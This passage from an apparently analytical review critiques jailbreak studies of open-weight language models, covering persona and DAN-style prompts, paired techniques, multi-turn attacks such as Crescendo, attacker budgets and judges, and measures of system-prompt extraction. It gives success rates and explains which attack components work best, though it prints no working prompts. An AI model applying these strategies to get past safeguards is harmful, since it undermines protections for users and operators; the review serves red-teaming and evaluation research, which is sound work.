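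Some of the zeros may not reflect safety. Phi-3 and Mistral often returned empty replies, and Jaiswal and colleagues suspect that a safety mechanism blocked the requests before the models started to write. But a downloaded model normally comes without a separate filter, so a fault in the test software could explain the empty replies equally well. The researchers left four models, including these two, out of the jailbreak test after missing replies, timeouts and interruptions in preliminary runs.

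Technical failures also affect the results for the remaining six models. The paper reports a vulnerability rate of about 67% for Gemma 3 1B, counting its 20 timeouts as failed attacks. The rate is 92% for the prompts it answered. Qwen3 4B completed no replies in the jailbreak test. It timed out on 12 prompts, and the published table doesn't account for the other 61, so its score of zero reflects missing data.

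As for personas, role-play is one of the study's five prompt categories. The others are question answering, basic compliance, instruction override, and long or multi-step prompts. Jaiswal and colleagues report no success rate for any of the five, nor how many prompts each contains. Their results therefore can't show whether role-play works better than a plain order to ignore the rules, or whether some models are weak against one and strong against the other. The closest they come is a breakdown of the jailbreak set by where the prompts came from:

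| Source of the prompts | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak writer's website, variant for DeepSeek | 50.00% |
| A Discord community for jailbreaks | 31.48% |
| Reddit, DAN prompts | 26.85% |
| Reddit forum on Venice AI | 22.22% |
| Reddit forum on running models locally | 3.33% |
| Reddit forum on AI jailbreaks | 0.00% |

The DAN prompts succeeded about as often as the jailbreak set as a whole, in which 101 of 438 attempts (23%) succeeded. Three years after DAN appeared, prompts of this type still sometimes worked on small open-weight models, but they had no clear advantage over the others. The exact percentage for the DAN prompts deserves little weight. It is consistent with 29 successes in 108 attempts, which would be the total if 18 prompts were each run on six models. In that case, timeouts and the missing Qwen3 4B replies lower the percentage.

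The prompts with the highest success rate combine several roles with orders to override earlier instructions. The difference from DAN could come from the roles, the orders, the combination of the two, or the prompts being newer and less common in the models' training data.

### A rate of 89.6% for role-play

*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (Pathade, 2025) reports a success rate for role-play by itself, and it is far higher than any rate in Jaiswal and colleagues' tables. Pathade sorted more than 1,400 prompts from jailbreak repositories, forums and academic collections by attack type, and tried them on GPT-4, Claude 2 and two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna-13B. All four models date from 2023, although the GPT-4 version was from March 2024. Role-play succeeded most often (89.6%), followed by logic traps (81.4%), encoding tricks (76.2%) and multi-turn conversations (68.7%).

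The 89.6% role-play success rate is pooled across all four models. Pathade reports overall rates for Mistral (71.3%) and Vicuna (69.4%) but no role-play rate for either. If every role-play prompt went to all four models, each model's role-play rate must be at least 58%, since the other three can't exceed 100%. Beyond that, the study doesn't show how well personas worked on its open-weight models. It also gives no rate for the same questions without an attack, so some of the 89.6% may come from questions the models would have answered anyway.

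The scoring may favour role-play. It combines a search for trigger words, a GPT model's verdict on whether the reply is harmful, and a measure of how much the reply differs in meaning from standard refusals. Pathade doesn't explain how the three signals are weighted. A reply in character can be full of trigger words and sound nothing like a refusal, yet contain nothing harmful. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, found that optimised personas cut refusals by 50–70% on several models, yet raised the share of harmful replies from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by less than eight percentage points. A judge that mainly looks for refusals would miss the difference between fewer refusals and more harmful replies.

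It is also unclear whether the prompts stayed fixed. Pathade reports that a successful jailbreak took an average of just under 17 minutes to produce for GPT-4 and 21.7 minutes for Mistral, which suggests that someone revised at least some prompts until they worked.

Other studies contradict Pathade's results for individual models. Pathade found GPT-4 the most vulnerable of the four models and Vicuna the least, but in Chu and colleagues' test, AIM succeeded on 99% of questions with a smaller Vicuna and 62% with GPT-4. Pathade reported a 71.3% attack success rate for Mistral 7B. Jaiswal and colleagues got no harmful replies from it, though its empty replies make that zero doubtful.

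The results by topic have a more serious problem. Pathade reports success rates of 85.5% for political content, 79.4% for legal content and 76.1% for explicit content. Shen and colleagues had already reported the same three figures for political lobbying, legal opinion and pornography, averaged over six models, at most two of which Pathade also tested. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce three identical figures to one decimal place, and Pathade doesn't attribute them to the earlier paper. They may have been copied from it by mistake. The role-play figure doesn't match any of Shen and colleagues' results, but until someone can check it against the underlying data, it is weak evidence that role-play beats other attacks, and even weaker evidence for the exact success rate.

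### When the outcome is a changed personality

Some operators care about a model's character for its own sake. The school from the earlier example may want its homework helper to be patient and encouraging, and a pupil who makes it rude has done damage even if it never writes anything dangerous. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of damage and, despite its title, doesn't measure harmful output.

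They gave each model a personality in the system prompt and had it fill in a personality questionnaire. Then they added adversarial text in the user's messages, leaving the system prompt alone, and repeated the questionnaire. The questionnaires score five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from 1 to 5. The researchers summarised the change as

STIR = 100 ÷ (4 × number of targeted traits) × Σ max(0, d × (score after − score before))

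The sum runs over the targeted traits, and d is +1 for a trait the attacker wants to raise and −1 for one the attacker wants to lower. The 4 is the largest change the scale allows. If the attacker lowers the homework helper's agreeableness from 4.6 to 2.6, it has moved two of the four possible points in the intended direction, so STIR is 50. Movement in the wrong direction counts as 0.

STIR (Successful Trait Influence Rate) measures a distance, despite its name. A score of 50 means that the targeted traits moved half of the possible range, not that half of the attempts worked, so STIR scores can't be compared directly with attack success rates.

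Sandhan and colleagues tested eight models, four of them open: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, the medical model MedGemma-27B and the role-playing model ChatHaruhi. Their new attack shifted most models' personality scores far towards the opposite of what the system prompt had set. They also adapted DAN-style role-play to the same purpose, and on a 44-item questionnaire this attack scored between 38 and 92 on the four open models and 0 on GPT-4o. Long stretches of unrelated text had almost no effect, so conversation length alone did not cause the shift. As in Geng and colleagues' formatting tests, a system prompt gave little protection against a user who asked for the opposite.

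Questionnaires may exaggerate what a user would notice. The new attack shows the model sample questionnaire answers, and a model that continues the pattern will score differently without necessarily behaving differently elsewhere. Sandhan and colleagues checked this on four models with scenarios from tutoring, mental health support and customer service. People and a language model rated the replies, and their ratings agreed closely. In these scenarios, the shifts reached about 30 on the most affected models, DeepSeek-V3 and the closed Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with more than 80 on the 44-item questionnaire. The models' behaviour did change, but far less than the near-complete reversal that the questionnaires suggest.

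The study leaves open whether a model with a reversed personality is also easier to jailbreak. Lu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this, but in their tests the kind of character mattered as well as its distance from the usual assistant, so a homework helper that has only become impatient might refuse dangerous requests as firmly as before.

### Tests of newer open-weight models

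In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested three larger and more recent open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1), using jailbreak prompts it describes only as public. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious prompts under jailbreaking, compared with 8% for US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5% to 12% for US models. The accounts may differ because the ranges separate results by topic and the single figures combine them.

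Either way, the gap is very large, but open weights may not explain it. The US systems in the evaluation included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. If the low US figures include gpt-oss, an open-weight model can resist public jailbreak prompts about as well as a closed one.

CAISI has since evaluated two models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Its headline finding on Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, concerns capability, and its preliminary 2026 results on Kimi K3 concern the ability to develop software exploits, so neither addresses personas.

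CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes jailbreak tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026 and CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and sent it 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first plainly and then with a jailbreak. For each model it tested, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the one that worked best.

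GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its replies, so an attacker who got an answer might have learned less from it. CAISI calls the model moderately robust to public jailbreaks, and potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it has evaluated. On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models, both with and without a jailbreak. It never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose, so an attacker would not need a persona for them.

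Many public jailbreaks are DAN or similar prompts, so some of CAISI's 30 may well be persona attacks. But CAISI reports a rate only for the best prompt on each model and does not identify that prompt's type. If the best prompt was a persona attack for one model and an encoding attack for another, the two rates are for different kinds of attack.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse in the *Security Stress Test* by the safety organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other terrorism, but low-skill attackers got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every domain. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, worked without any changes. These rates cover jailbreaks in general, not personas specifically, but the test shows that a newly released model can still be vulnerable to an old public prompt, as DeepSeek-V3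 was to AIM. The Llama 3 models, by contrast, refused prompts of the same age almost every time.

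## Controlled tests of chaining, in one prompt and across a conversation

The most successful prompts in Jaiswal and colleagues' jailbreak set combined several techniques, but their success does not show how much combining the techniques contributed. One team has measured this for pairs of techniques in a single prompt by testing each technique alone and then combined, with the same requests and judge. Cisco, a networking and security company, tested eight open-weight models in 2025 and reported success rates 2 to 10 times higher in conversations of several turns than with single messages. This comparison is less controlled because the goals of the single messages and the conversations were not matched, and a conversation may give the attacker more chances.

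### Two techniques in one prompt

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve common jailbreak techniques, alone and then in pairs. For each technique, they instructed a language model to rewrite a harmful request in that style. To combine two techniques, they fed one rewriter's output into another. The order can matter, because putting a translated request into a story gives a different prompt from translating the whole story. The twelve techniques therefore make 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs.

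The researchers applied every pair to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and sent the results to DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Only DeepSeek's model is open-weight, and they used it through the company's online service without recording which version they got. They deliberately chose fairly permissive models because they couldn't see how the techniques interact if a model blocked every weak one.

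An attempt counted as a success only if one classifier judged the reply unsafe and another judged that it fulfilled the original request. The safety classifier, GPT-4o mini, agreed with human labels on 94.35% of 10,798 public examples. Bugnot and colleagues report no accuracy for the other classifier.

| Technique used alone | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
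| Role-play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| Average without fictional framing | 7.3% | 9.8% | 3.4% |

Fictional framing, which places the request inside a story, was the only technique that worked well alone on all three models. Role-play did much worse than Lu and colleagues' persona attacks, and than AIM did on DeepSeek-V3. The choice of character probably explains much of the difference, since Bugnot and colleagues' role-play example casts the model as an ordinary professional rather than someone likely to comply.

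The two techniques are also hard to separate, since a story normally has characters, and Giarrusso and colleagues group them together. The persona rate on DeepSeek is 8% or 63%, depending on how one separates them.

Bugnot and colleagues didn't measure how often the models answered the plain requests, with no technique applied. Paraphrasing, which arguably disguises a request least, succeeded at most 2.9% of the time, so the models probably refused nearly all the plain requests.

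### When a pair counts as a gain

Bugnot and colleagues counted a pair as successful only if it met two criteria, which they call completeness and validity.

Completeness means that both techniques are still recognisable in the final prompt. A second rewrite can erase the first, in which case the test would measure only one technique. A separate classifier checked for each technique. These classifiers averaged 91.67% accuracy on 266 prompts that the researchers labelled by hand.

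A pair of techniques is valid if it succeeds more often than either one does alone. Suppose that role-play combined with fictional framing succeeded 40% of the time on DeepSeek. The pair would fail this criterion, because fictional framing alone succeeds 63.1% of the time. A researcher who compared the pair only with role-play would still report a large gain from chaining, because 40% is almost five times the rate for role-play alone.

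Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (about 7 to 18) met both criteria. No pair improved consistently on all three models.

### Why most pairs gained nothing

Many techniques became unrecognisable when combined. On DeepSeek, the median pair left both techniques recognisable in only 134 of the 520 prompts. Most pairs that began by scrambling characters left both recognisable in none, because the next rewriter tidied up or lost the scrambled text. Bugnot and colleagues dropped the pairs that fell below the median for each model, since a rate based on a handful of prompts is unreliable. They then present the fraction of pairs that remained, roughly half, as a finding about how often techniques survive together. But a cut at the median keeps about half of the pairs whatever the data look like, so the median itself is more informative.

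The cut also affects the headline figure of 5% to 14%, because the formula divides by all 132 pairs, including those the researchers had dropped. Among the roughly 66 pairs that remained, about 10% to 28% gained.

Other pairs failed because one technique was much stronger than the other. Fictional framing is part of 22 of the 132 pairs. Adding it to a weak technique usually raised the success rate, but the result stayed below the rate for fictional framing alone. Bugnot and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent, which is hard to reconcile with their discussion, where they name fictional framing among the techniques that gain from combination.

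In a third group, built around a plain order to ignore earlier instructions, the pairs kept both techniques in 338 of 520 prompts on average but succeeded only 0.76% of the time. Disguising a request in two ways doesn't help if the model can still recognise it.

The count of successful pairs is uncertain. A pair counts as successful if its rate exceeds the better technique's by any amount, and the researchers report no significance tests. For a pair that succeeds 10% of the time on 134 prompts, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so some of the 7 to 18 successful pairs may be due to chance. The rates are also not directly comparable, because a pair's rate covers only the prompts in which both techniques survived, while the single-technique rates cover all 520. If techniques survive together mainly on certain kinds of request, part of any difference in rates comes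 from the requests.

Chance cannot explain why so few pairs beat their better technique, though. If adding a second technique made no difference, random variation alone would lead a large share of pairs to do so, perhaps close to half. The actual share is far lower, so a typical pair did worse than its better technique alone.

The hypothesis that combinations succeed because safety training didn't cover them does not hold as a general rule in these tests. It may still hold for particular combinations on particular models, where the few gains appeared.

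The result also needn't conflict with Damianakis and Psounis's finding that a typical published attack template combines three techniques. Bugnot and colleagues tried every pair without looking at the model's replies or adjusting anything, and they present the outcome as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. People who publish templates have usually kept only the combinations that worked. A person writing one prompt by hand would also notice if the second technique had erased the first. Bugnot and colleagues cite *SequentialBreak* (2025) as substantially improving on single prompts by using a sequence of prompts within one message.

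### Eight open-weight models in conversation

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco researchers tested eight open-weight models with single messages and with conversations. For the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 adversarial prompts, drawn at random from a private database, and scored one reply to each. The prompts covered threats such as malicious code, misinformation and the disclosure of sensitive information, and many already used jailbreak techniques.

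For the multi-turn test, the researchers defined 96 malicious goals. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2022–23, pursued each goal with five strategies, adapting its messages to the target model's replies, and also judged whether the attack had succeeded. Conversations averaged 5–10 turns.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Multi-turn ÷ single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
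| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (2025) | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B (2025) | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% | 4.9 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the published rates and range from 1.7 to 8.5. Chang and colleagues report a "2x to 10x" increase, which overstates both ends of this range.

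Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers ran the test with AI Validation, part of its AI Defense product, and they advise organisations to adopt "advanced AI security solutions" such as guardrails and monitoring, which Cisco sells. This is a reason to check the wording against the figures, though it doesn't make the rates wrong. For example, Chang and colleagues describe all eight models as highly susceptible to multi-turn attacks, although about three-quarters of the attacks on Gemma failed.

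A low single-turn attack success rate did not guarantee a low multi-turn rate. Qwen3 32B resisted single messages slightly better than Gemma 3 1B, but multi-turn attacks succeeded on it more than three times as often as on Gemma. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b had the same single-turn rate, but their multi-turn rates differed by almost 15 percentage points. Single-turn results alone are therefore a poor basis for choosing between these models for long chats.

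Chang and colleagues attribute the gaps to the developers' priorities. They argue that Meta, Mistral and Alibaba focus on capability and leave safety to whoever deploys the model, while Google and OpenAI put more effort into alignment. They inferred this from the developers' technical reports after seeing the results, and with only eight models, many other explanations would also fit the data.

The ranking also depends on how the gap is measured. Qwen3 32B has the largest gap in percentage points and gpt-oss-20b one of the smallest, but Phi-4 has the highest ratio, and gpt-oss-20b has a higher ratio than Mistral Large 2. Gemma 3 1B is the clearest case of a small gap on both measures, and it is also by far the smallest model. A model with one billion parameters may lose track of a long conversation or fail to write anything useful enough to count as harmful, so its low rate needn't reflect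 better alignment. Gemma 3 1B was among the most vulnerable models in Jaiswal and colleagues' tests.

### Five strategies with almost the same success rate

The five strategies chain instructions in different ways. Escalation is the Crescendo approach, and role-play is a persona attack carried on over several turns. In decomposition, the attacker splits the goal into parts and combines the answers. In ambiguity, the attacker keeps the purpose of the conversation unclear. In refusal reframing, the attacker recasts a request after the model has declined it.

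| Model | Ambiguity | Escalation | Decomposition | Role-play | Refusal reframing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 94.8% | 92.7% | 95.0% | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.3% | 85.3% | 91.3% | 87.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.2% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.9% | 80.2% | 79.7% | 71.5% | 82.4% |
| Phi-4 | 49.1% | 49.2% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 60.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48.2% | 50.3% | 47.6% | 46.3% | 49.3% |
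| gpt-oss-20b | 37.7% | 38.3% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.6% | 23.9% | 25.5% | 19.8% | 32.6% |
| Unweighted mean | 65.7% | 63.7% | 65.4% | 61.7% | 65.1% |

In this test, results varied far more between models than between attack strategies. The strategy means lie within about four percentage points of each other, while the models range from 25.86% to 92.78% overall. The highest and lowest models are at least 56 points apart under every strategy, but no model's results differ by more than about 15 points across strategies.

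Role-play has the lowest mean. It was the least successful strategy on four of the eight models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5-Air, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 1B) and the most successful on none. In Pathade's ranking, by contrast, role-play came first among all attack types. The difference between role-play and the other strategies is too small to justify a ranking here, but the results don't support the idea that personas are unusually powerful in conversation.

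Refusal reframing was the least successful strategy on the three most vulnerable models and the most successful on Phi-4, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 1B. This may be because the strategy needs a refusal to reframe, so it has more opportunities against models that refuse often. The published rates aren't enough to confirm this, because Chang and colleagues don't report how often each model refused during a conversation.

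The five strategies may also be more alike in practice than their names suggest. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all the attacking messages and could read the target's replies under every strategy. If it drifted towards the same kind of follow-up question in every conversation, the rates would converge. Chang and colleagues don't report whether the conversations kept to their assigned strategies. Bugnot and colleagues' completeness check tested the equivalent for single prompts.

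### How much of the gap comes from extra attempts

An attacker in a conversation can try again after a refusal, which a single message doesn't allow. Treating the attempts as independent gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. On DeepSeek-V3.1, a single message failed 81.93% of the time, so eight independent messages would all fail with probability 0.8193^8, or about 0.20. At least one would therefore succeed about 80% of the time, which is also the multi-turn rate.

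The same calculation gives about 8 attempts for gpt-oss-20b, 9 for GLM-4.5-Air, 11 for Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Phi-4, 15 for Qwen3 32B and fewer than 2 for Gemma 3 1B. Conversations averaged 5–10 turns, so repetition alone could in principle explain the whole gap on some models and much of it on others.

That is close to the most that repetition alone could achieve, because requests differ in difficulty and many turns in an escalating conversation are harmless preparation rather than attempts at the goal. An attacker who learns from each reply could still do better.

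Chang and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the same prompt may raise the success rate, and they leave tests with three and five repetitions for future work. Without those tests, it is unclear how much of the gap they report is due to conversation.

Evidence from other models shows that repetition alone can have a large effect. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, without any jailbreak. In their main test, with one reply per request, no request succeeded. When they sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request, 50% of the requests got at least one reply that a strict judge counted as harmful. Every request succeeded under a lenient judge that only checked that refusal phrases were absent.

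Cisco's attacker had far fewer than 100 replies. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would mean about 7% after ten. The figure after ten tries would be higher if some requests were easier than others. A judge that scores 100 replies to a request also has 100 chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one, and some replies in the experiment were incoherent or off topic. The same risk applies to any conversation in which the judge scores more than one reply.

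*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) gives figures for numbers of turns closer to Cisco's. The experiment tested two small open-weight models against an automated attacker, here following a role-play template, that revised its prompt between rounds. The expected rates in the table assume that each round is an independent try with the same success rate as the first.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Expected | Round 3 | Expected |
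|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19% | 42% | 34% | 53% | 47% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28% | 53% | 48% | 61% | 63% |

Repetition alone would probably produce most of the increase. The attacker's revisions seem to have added several points on Mistral and little on Qwen, although they may have added more, since the formula tends to overestimate the effect of repetition. A persona attack's success rate can therefore rise from 19% to 53% on the same model with no change in the persona technique.

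The *MultiBreak* benchmark (2026), however, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful goals, counting only one attempt at each, and found that the conversations exposed more failures. The advantage of a conversation can therefore come from more than a larger number of full attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues' measurements suggest that earlier turns make the model treat a harmful reply as benign, which could explain the difference.

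An automated system wrote the single-turn prompts in *MultiBreak*, and a better one might have narrowed the difference between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The benchmark's closer analysis also concentrates on the categories where single-turn attacks had done worst. Categories chosen for their low success rates tend to show higher rates in any second test, partly by chance, so the gains there probably exaggerate the benefit of extra turns.

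*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco's follow-up, ran single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time in single messages and 73.35% in conversation, much as with the open-weight models. But attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in conversation, by 34.74 percentage points for one of them. If a conversation only gave the attacker more chances at the same requests, no model should improve by that much. The single-turn and multi-turn tests must therefore differ in some other way, such as the difficulty of the goals or the quality of the prompts, and those differences presumably affected the 2025 results too.

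### What Cisco counted as an attempt

A more basic problem with the 2025 figures is that the published rates are too precise for the number of conversations reported. Chang and colleagues describe 499 conversations across all eight models and say that they counted a success when the attacker achieved the goal of the conversation. Split across eight models and five strategies, that would leave about 12 conversations for each rate in the strategy table. But the exact rate for escalation against Mistral Large 2 is 92.69%, and no fraction with a denominator below 178 rounds to that figure.

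The 499 may be the count for each model, which would roughly match 96 goals times five strategies. But that would still give only about 100 conversations per strategy, so the rates must be based on something more numerous, such as several attacks within each conversation. Conley and Chang count this way in the follow-up, where 1,456 conversations contain 6,986 attacks, or about 4.8 each.

If the 2025 rates also count attacks within conversations, then every failed attack lowers the rate, and extra attempts do not inflate it in the way the formula describes. The gap between 13.11% and 64.21% would then be due less to repetition and more to adaptation, accumulated context or easier goals. The share of conversations with at least one success would also be higher than the published rate. If the rates count whole conversations, as described, the calculations above apply. The report doesn't contain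 enough information to determine which of the two the rates count.

The doubt about the unit also makes it impossible to calculate a proper margin of error. Attacks within one conversation share a goal, a history and a target, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Treating several hundred of them as independent would make the rates look more certain than they are. The large differences between models would almost certainly remain after a correction, but the four-point spread between strategies might disappear.

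### What the attacker's budget adds

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt five published multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, in a common framework to test them all with the same budget and judge. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the attacking messages and GPT-4o judged the replies. Two of the four target models were open-weight: Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024.

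Conversations were limited to five turns, but an attack could retry a failed turn, and some attacks could also restart the conversation. The larger budget allowed up to 50 messages per request, while the smaller one allowed up to 10 and no restarts. Because the turn limit was the same under both budgets, the difference in results measures the value of extra tries, not of longer conversations.

Allowing fewer tries greatly reduced the success rates of some attacks but had little effect on others. On Llama 3 70B, the smaller budget cut one attack's success rate from 59.8% to 23.9% and lowered two others by 13 and 21 points. Crescendo's rate was 72.3% with the larger budget and 73.0% with the smaller, and the fifth attack's stayed at 92.5%. The attacks that lost most could switch to a new approach after a failed conversation or go back repeatedly, so a high success rate for them partly reflects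 how long they were allowed to search.

The judge made an even larger difference. Each attack came with its own judge, and some were lenient. Zhang and colleagues rescored the larger-budget results, counting a success only if three different judging instructions all resulted in that verdict. On Llama 3 70B, the attack with the 92.5% success rate dropped to 23.3%, while Crescendo dropped from 72.3% to 64.8%.

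Crescendo ranked fourth of five on each Llama model when every attack used its own judge and the larger budget. With both controls in place, it ranked first, with 63.5% on Llama 3 70B and 45.9% on Llama 3 8B. The attack that had led on Llama 3 70B fell from 97.5% to 40.3%.

Requiring all three judges to agree may understate what attacks with lenient judges can achieve. An attack stops when its own judge scores a reply as a success. If that judge passes a vague reply in the second turn, the attack never uses its remaining turns, which might have produced a reply that satisfied the stricter judges too. Some of the drop from 92.5% to 23.3% may therefore come from stopping too early. A fairer test would rerun every attack with the strict judge guiding it from the start.

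### Which parts of the attack matter

Zhang and colleagues then split each attack into parts and swapped them one at a time, starting with Crescendo. They swapped the component that writes the attacker's messages, the component that revises a message after a refusal, and the rules for when to continue, retry or stop.

The message writer mattered most. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's message writer with another attack's, the success rate fell substantially. Changing an attack's method of revising messages or its rules for continuing had moderate effects. The two attacks with the most successful message writers both write each message based on the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance. They tentatively suggest that this use of the model's replies explains the advantage.

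If they are right, the benefit of a conversation lies less in the number of turns than in what the attacker learns between them. That would also fit the earlier observation that Crescendo needs few retries. But the evidence is narrow, because the exchange of parts used GPT-4o, a closed model, as its only target, and the researchers had to simplify some parts to make them compatible. A message writer designed for its own attack's retry rules may do badly in another attack, even if it worked well in the original.

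Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs a prepared set of different strategies. They compared an attack that gives each run a new strategy with Crescendo's message writer, which keeps one strategy but varies its wording at random. Both used the same revision method and stopping rules. Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs and the other attack improved more slowly, but in the end they did about equally well.

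That result agrees with Cisco's finding that the named strategy hardly affects the average success rate. Multi-turn attacks can still differ widely in effectiveness. Under equal conditions, the five attacks in MT-JailBench ranged from 17.6% to 63.5% on Llama 3 70B, a spread of 46 points, compared with about four points between the means of Cisco's five strategies. Both tests used a single model to write the messages, but Cisco changed the strategy, while the attacks in MT-JailBench differed in how they planned, adapted and retried. How an attack uses the conversation seems to matter much more than its named strategy.

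### Multi-turn results for newer open-weight models

Zhang and colleagues combined strong parts from two of the attacks, and the combined attack outperformed both on 19 of 21 models. For this test, they allowed up to 20 messages per request and no restarts, and used a single judge that scores replies on a five-point scale. Twelve of the 21 models have open weights.

| Open-weight model | Crescendo | Combined attack |
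|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (2025) | 87.4% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (2025) | 74.2% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 68.6% | 88.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 65.4% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 64.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 64.8% | 89.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 63.5% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | 62.9% | 83.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (2026) | 58.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 57.9% | 71.1% |
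| Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | 48.4% | 78.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 42.1% | 56.0% |

Newer open-weight models are not clearly safer in conversation. Both Llama 4 models fall between the two Llama 3 models on Crescendo, and Ministral 3 did worse than either. The three models from 2026 are among the five most resistant to Crescendo, but the attack still succeeded on 42% to 58% of requests. Larger models are not clearly safer either, since the larger Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3 models all did worse on Crescendo than the smaller models in the same family.

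These rates aren't directly comparable with Cisco's. Cisco measured 85.3% for escalation against Llama 3.3 70B, and Zhang and colleagues measured 68.6% for Crescendo against the earlier Llama 3 70B, but the two tests used different goals, attacking models and judges. Comparisons within the table are more reliable.

Crescendo averaged 45% across the nine closed models in the same test, compared with 63% across the twelve open-weight ones. The two groups overlap widely: GPT-4o, at 78.6%, did worse than all but one of the open-weight models, while Claude Haiku 4.5, at 21.4%, did better than all of them. Zhang and colleagues caution that the results for closed models may include the effects of filters and monitoring that providers run around their models.

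Reasoning before answering may also affect these results. When Conley and Chang turned on reasoning in the closed model Grok 4.1 Fast and changed nothing else, its multi-turn success rate fell by 44.83 percentage points. The open-weight results don't show a clear effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 and both Nemotron models ran with reasoning enabled, but only Nemotron 3 Super did well, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test any of the three with reasoning off.

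## System prompt extraction in benchmarks and in deployed applications

Judges often disagree about whether a reply is harmful, as the rescoring in MT-JailBench showed. Extraction tests can avoid much of this problem if the testers write the system prompt themselves, because they can then compare the model's reply with the true text. Outside auditors of real applications don't have that text, and neither do attackers.

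### Measuring how much of the prompt came out

Suppose the school's homework helper runs on a system prompt of 12 words: "Give pupils hints but never full answers, and stay patient and kind." The strictest measure, exact match, is 1 if the reply is identical to the prompt and 0 otherwise. Substring match is 1 if the prompt appears word for word somewhere in the reply. ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Its recall version divides the length of that series by the length of the true prompt:

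ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest common series ÷ words in the true prompt

| Invented reply | Exact match | Substring match | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt, after a short introduction | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Give students hints but never complete answers, and stay patient and kind. | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Give pupils hints and full answers, and stay patient and kind. | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
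| Offer clues instead of solutions, in a gentle and friendly way. | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The second reply changes two words and keeps ten in order, so its recall is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. The third also keeps ten and has the same recall, but it omits "but never", which reverses the meaning of the school's rule. The last reply reveals the rule in other words and has a recall near zero.

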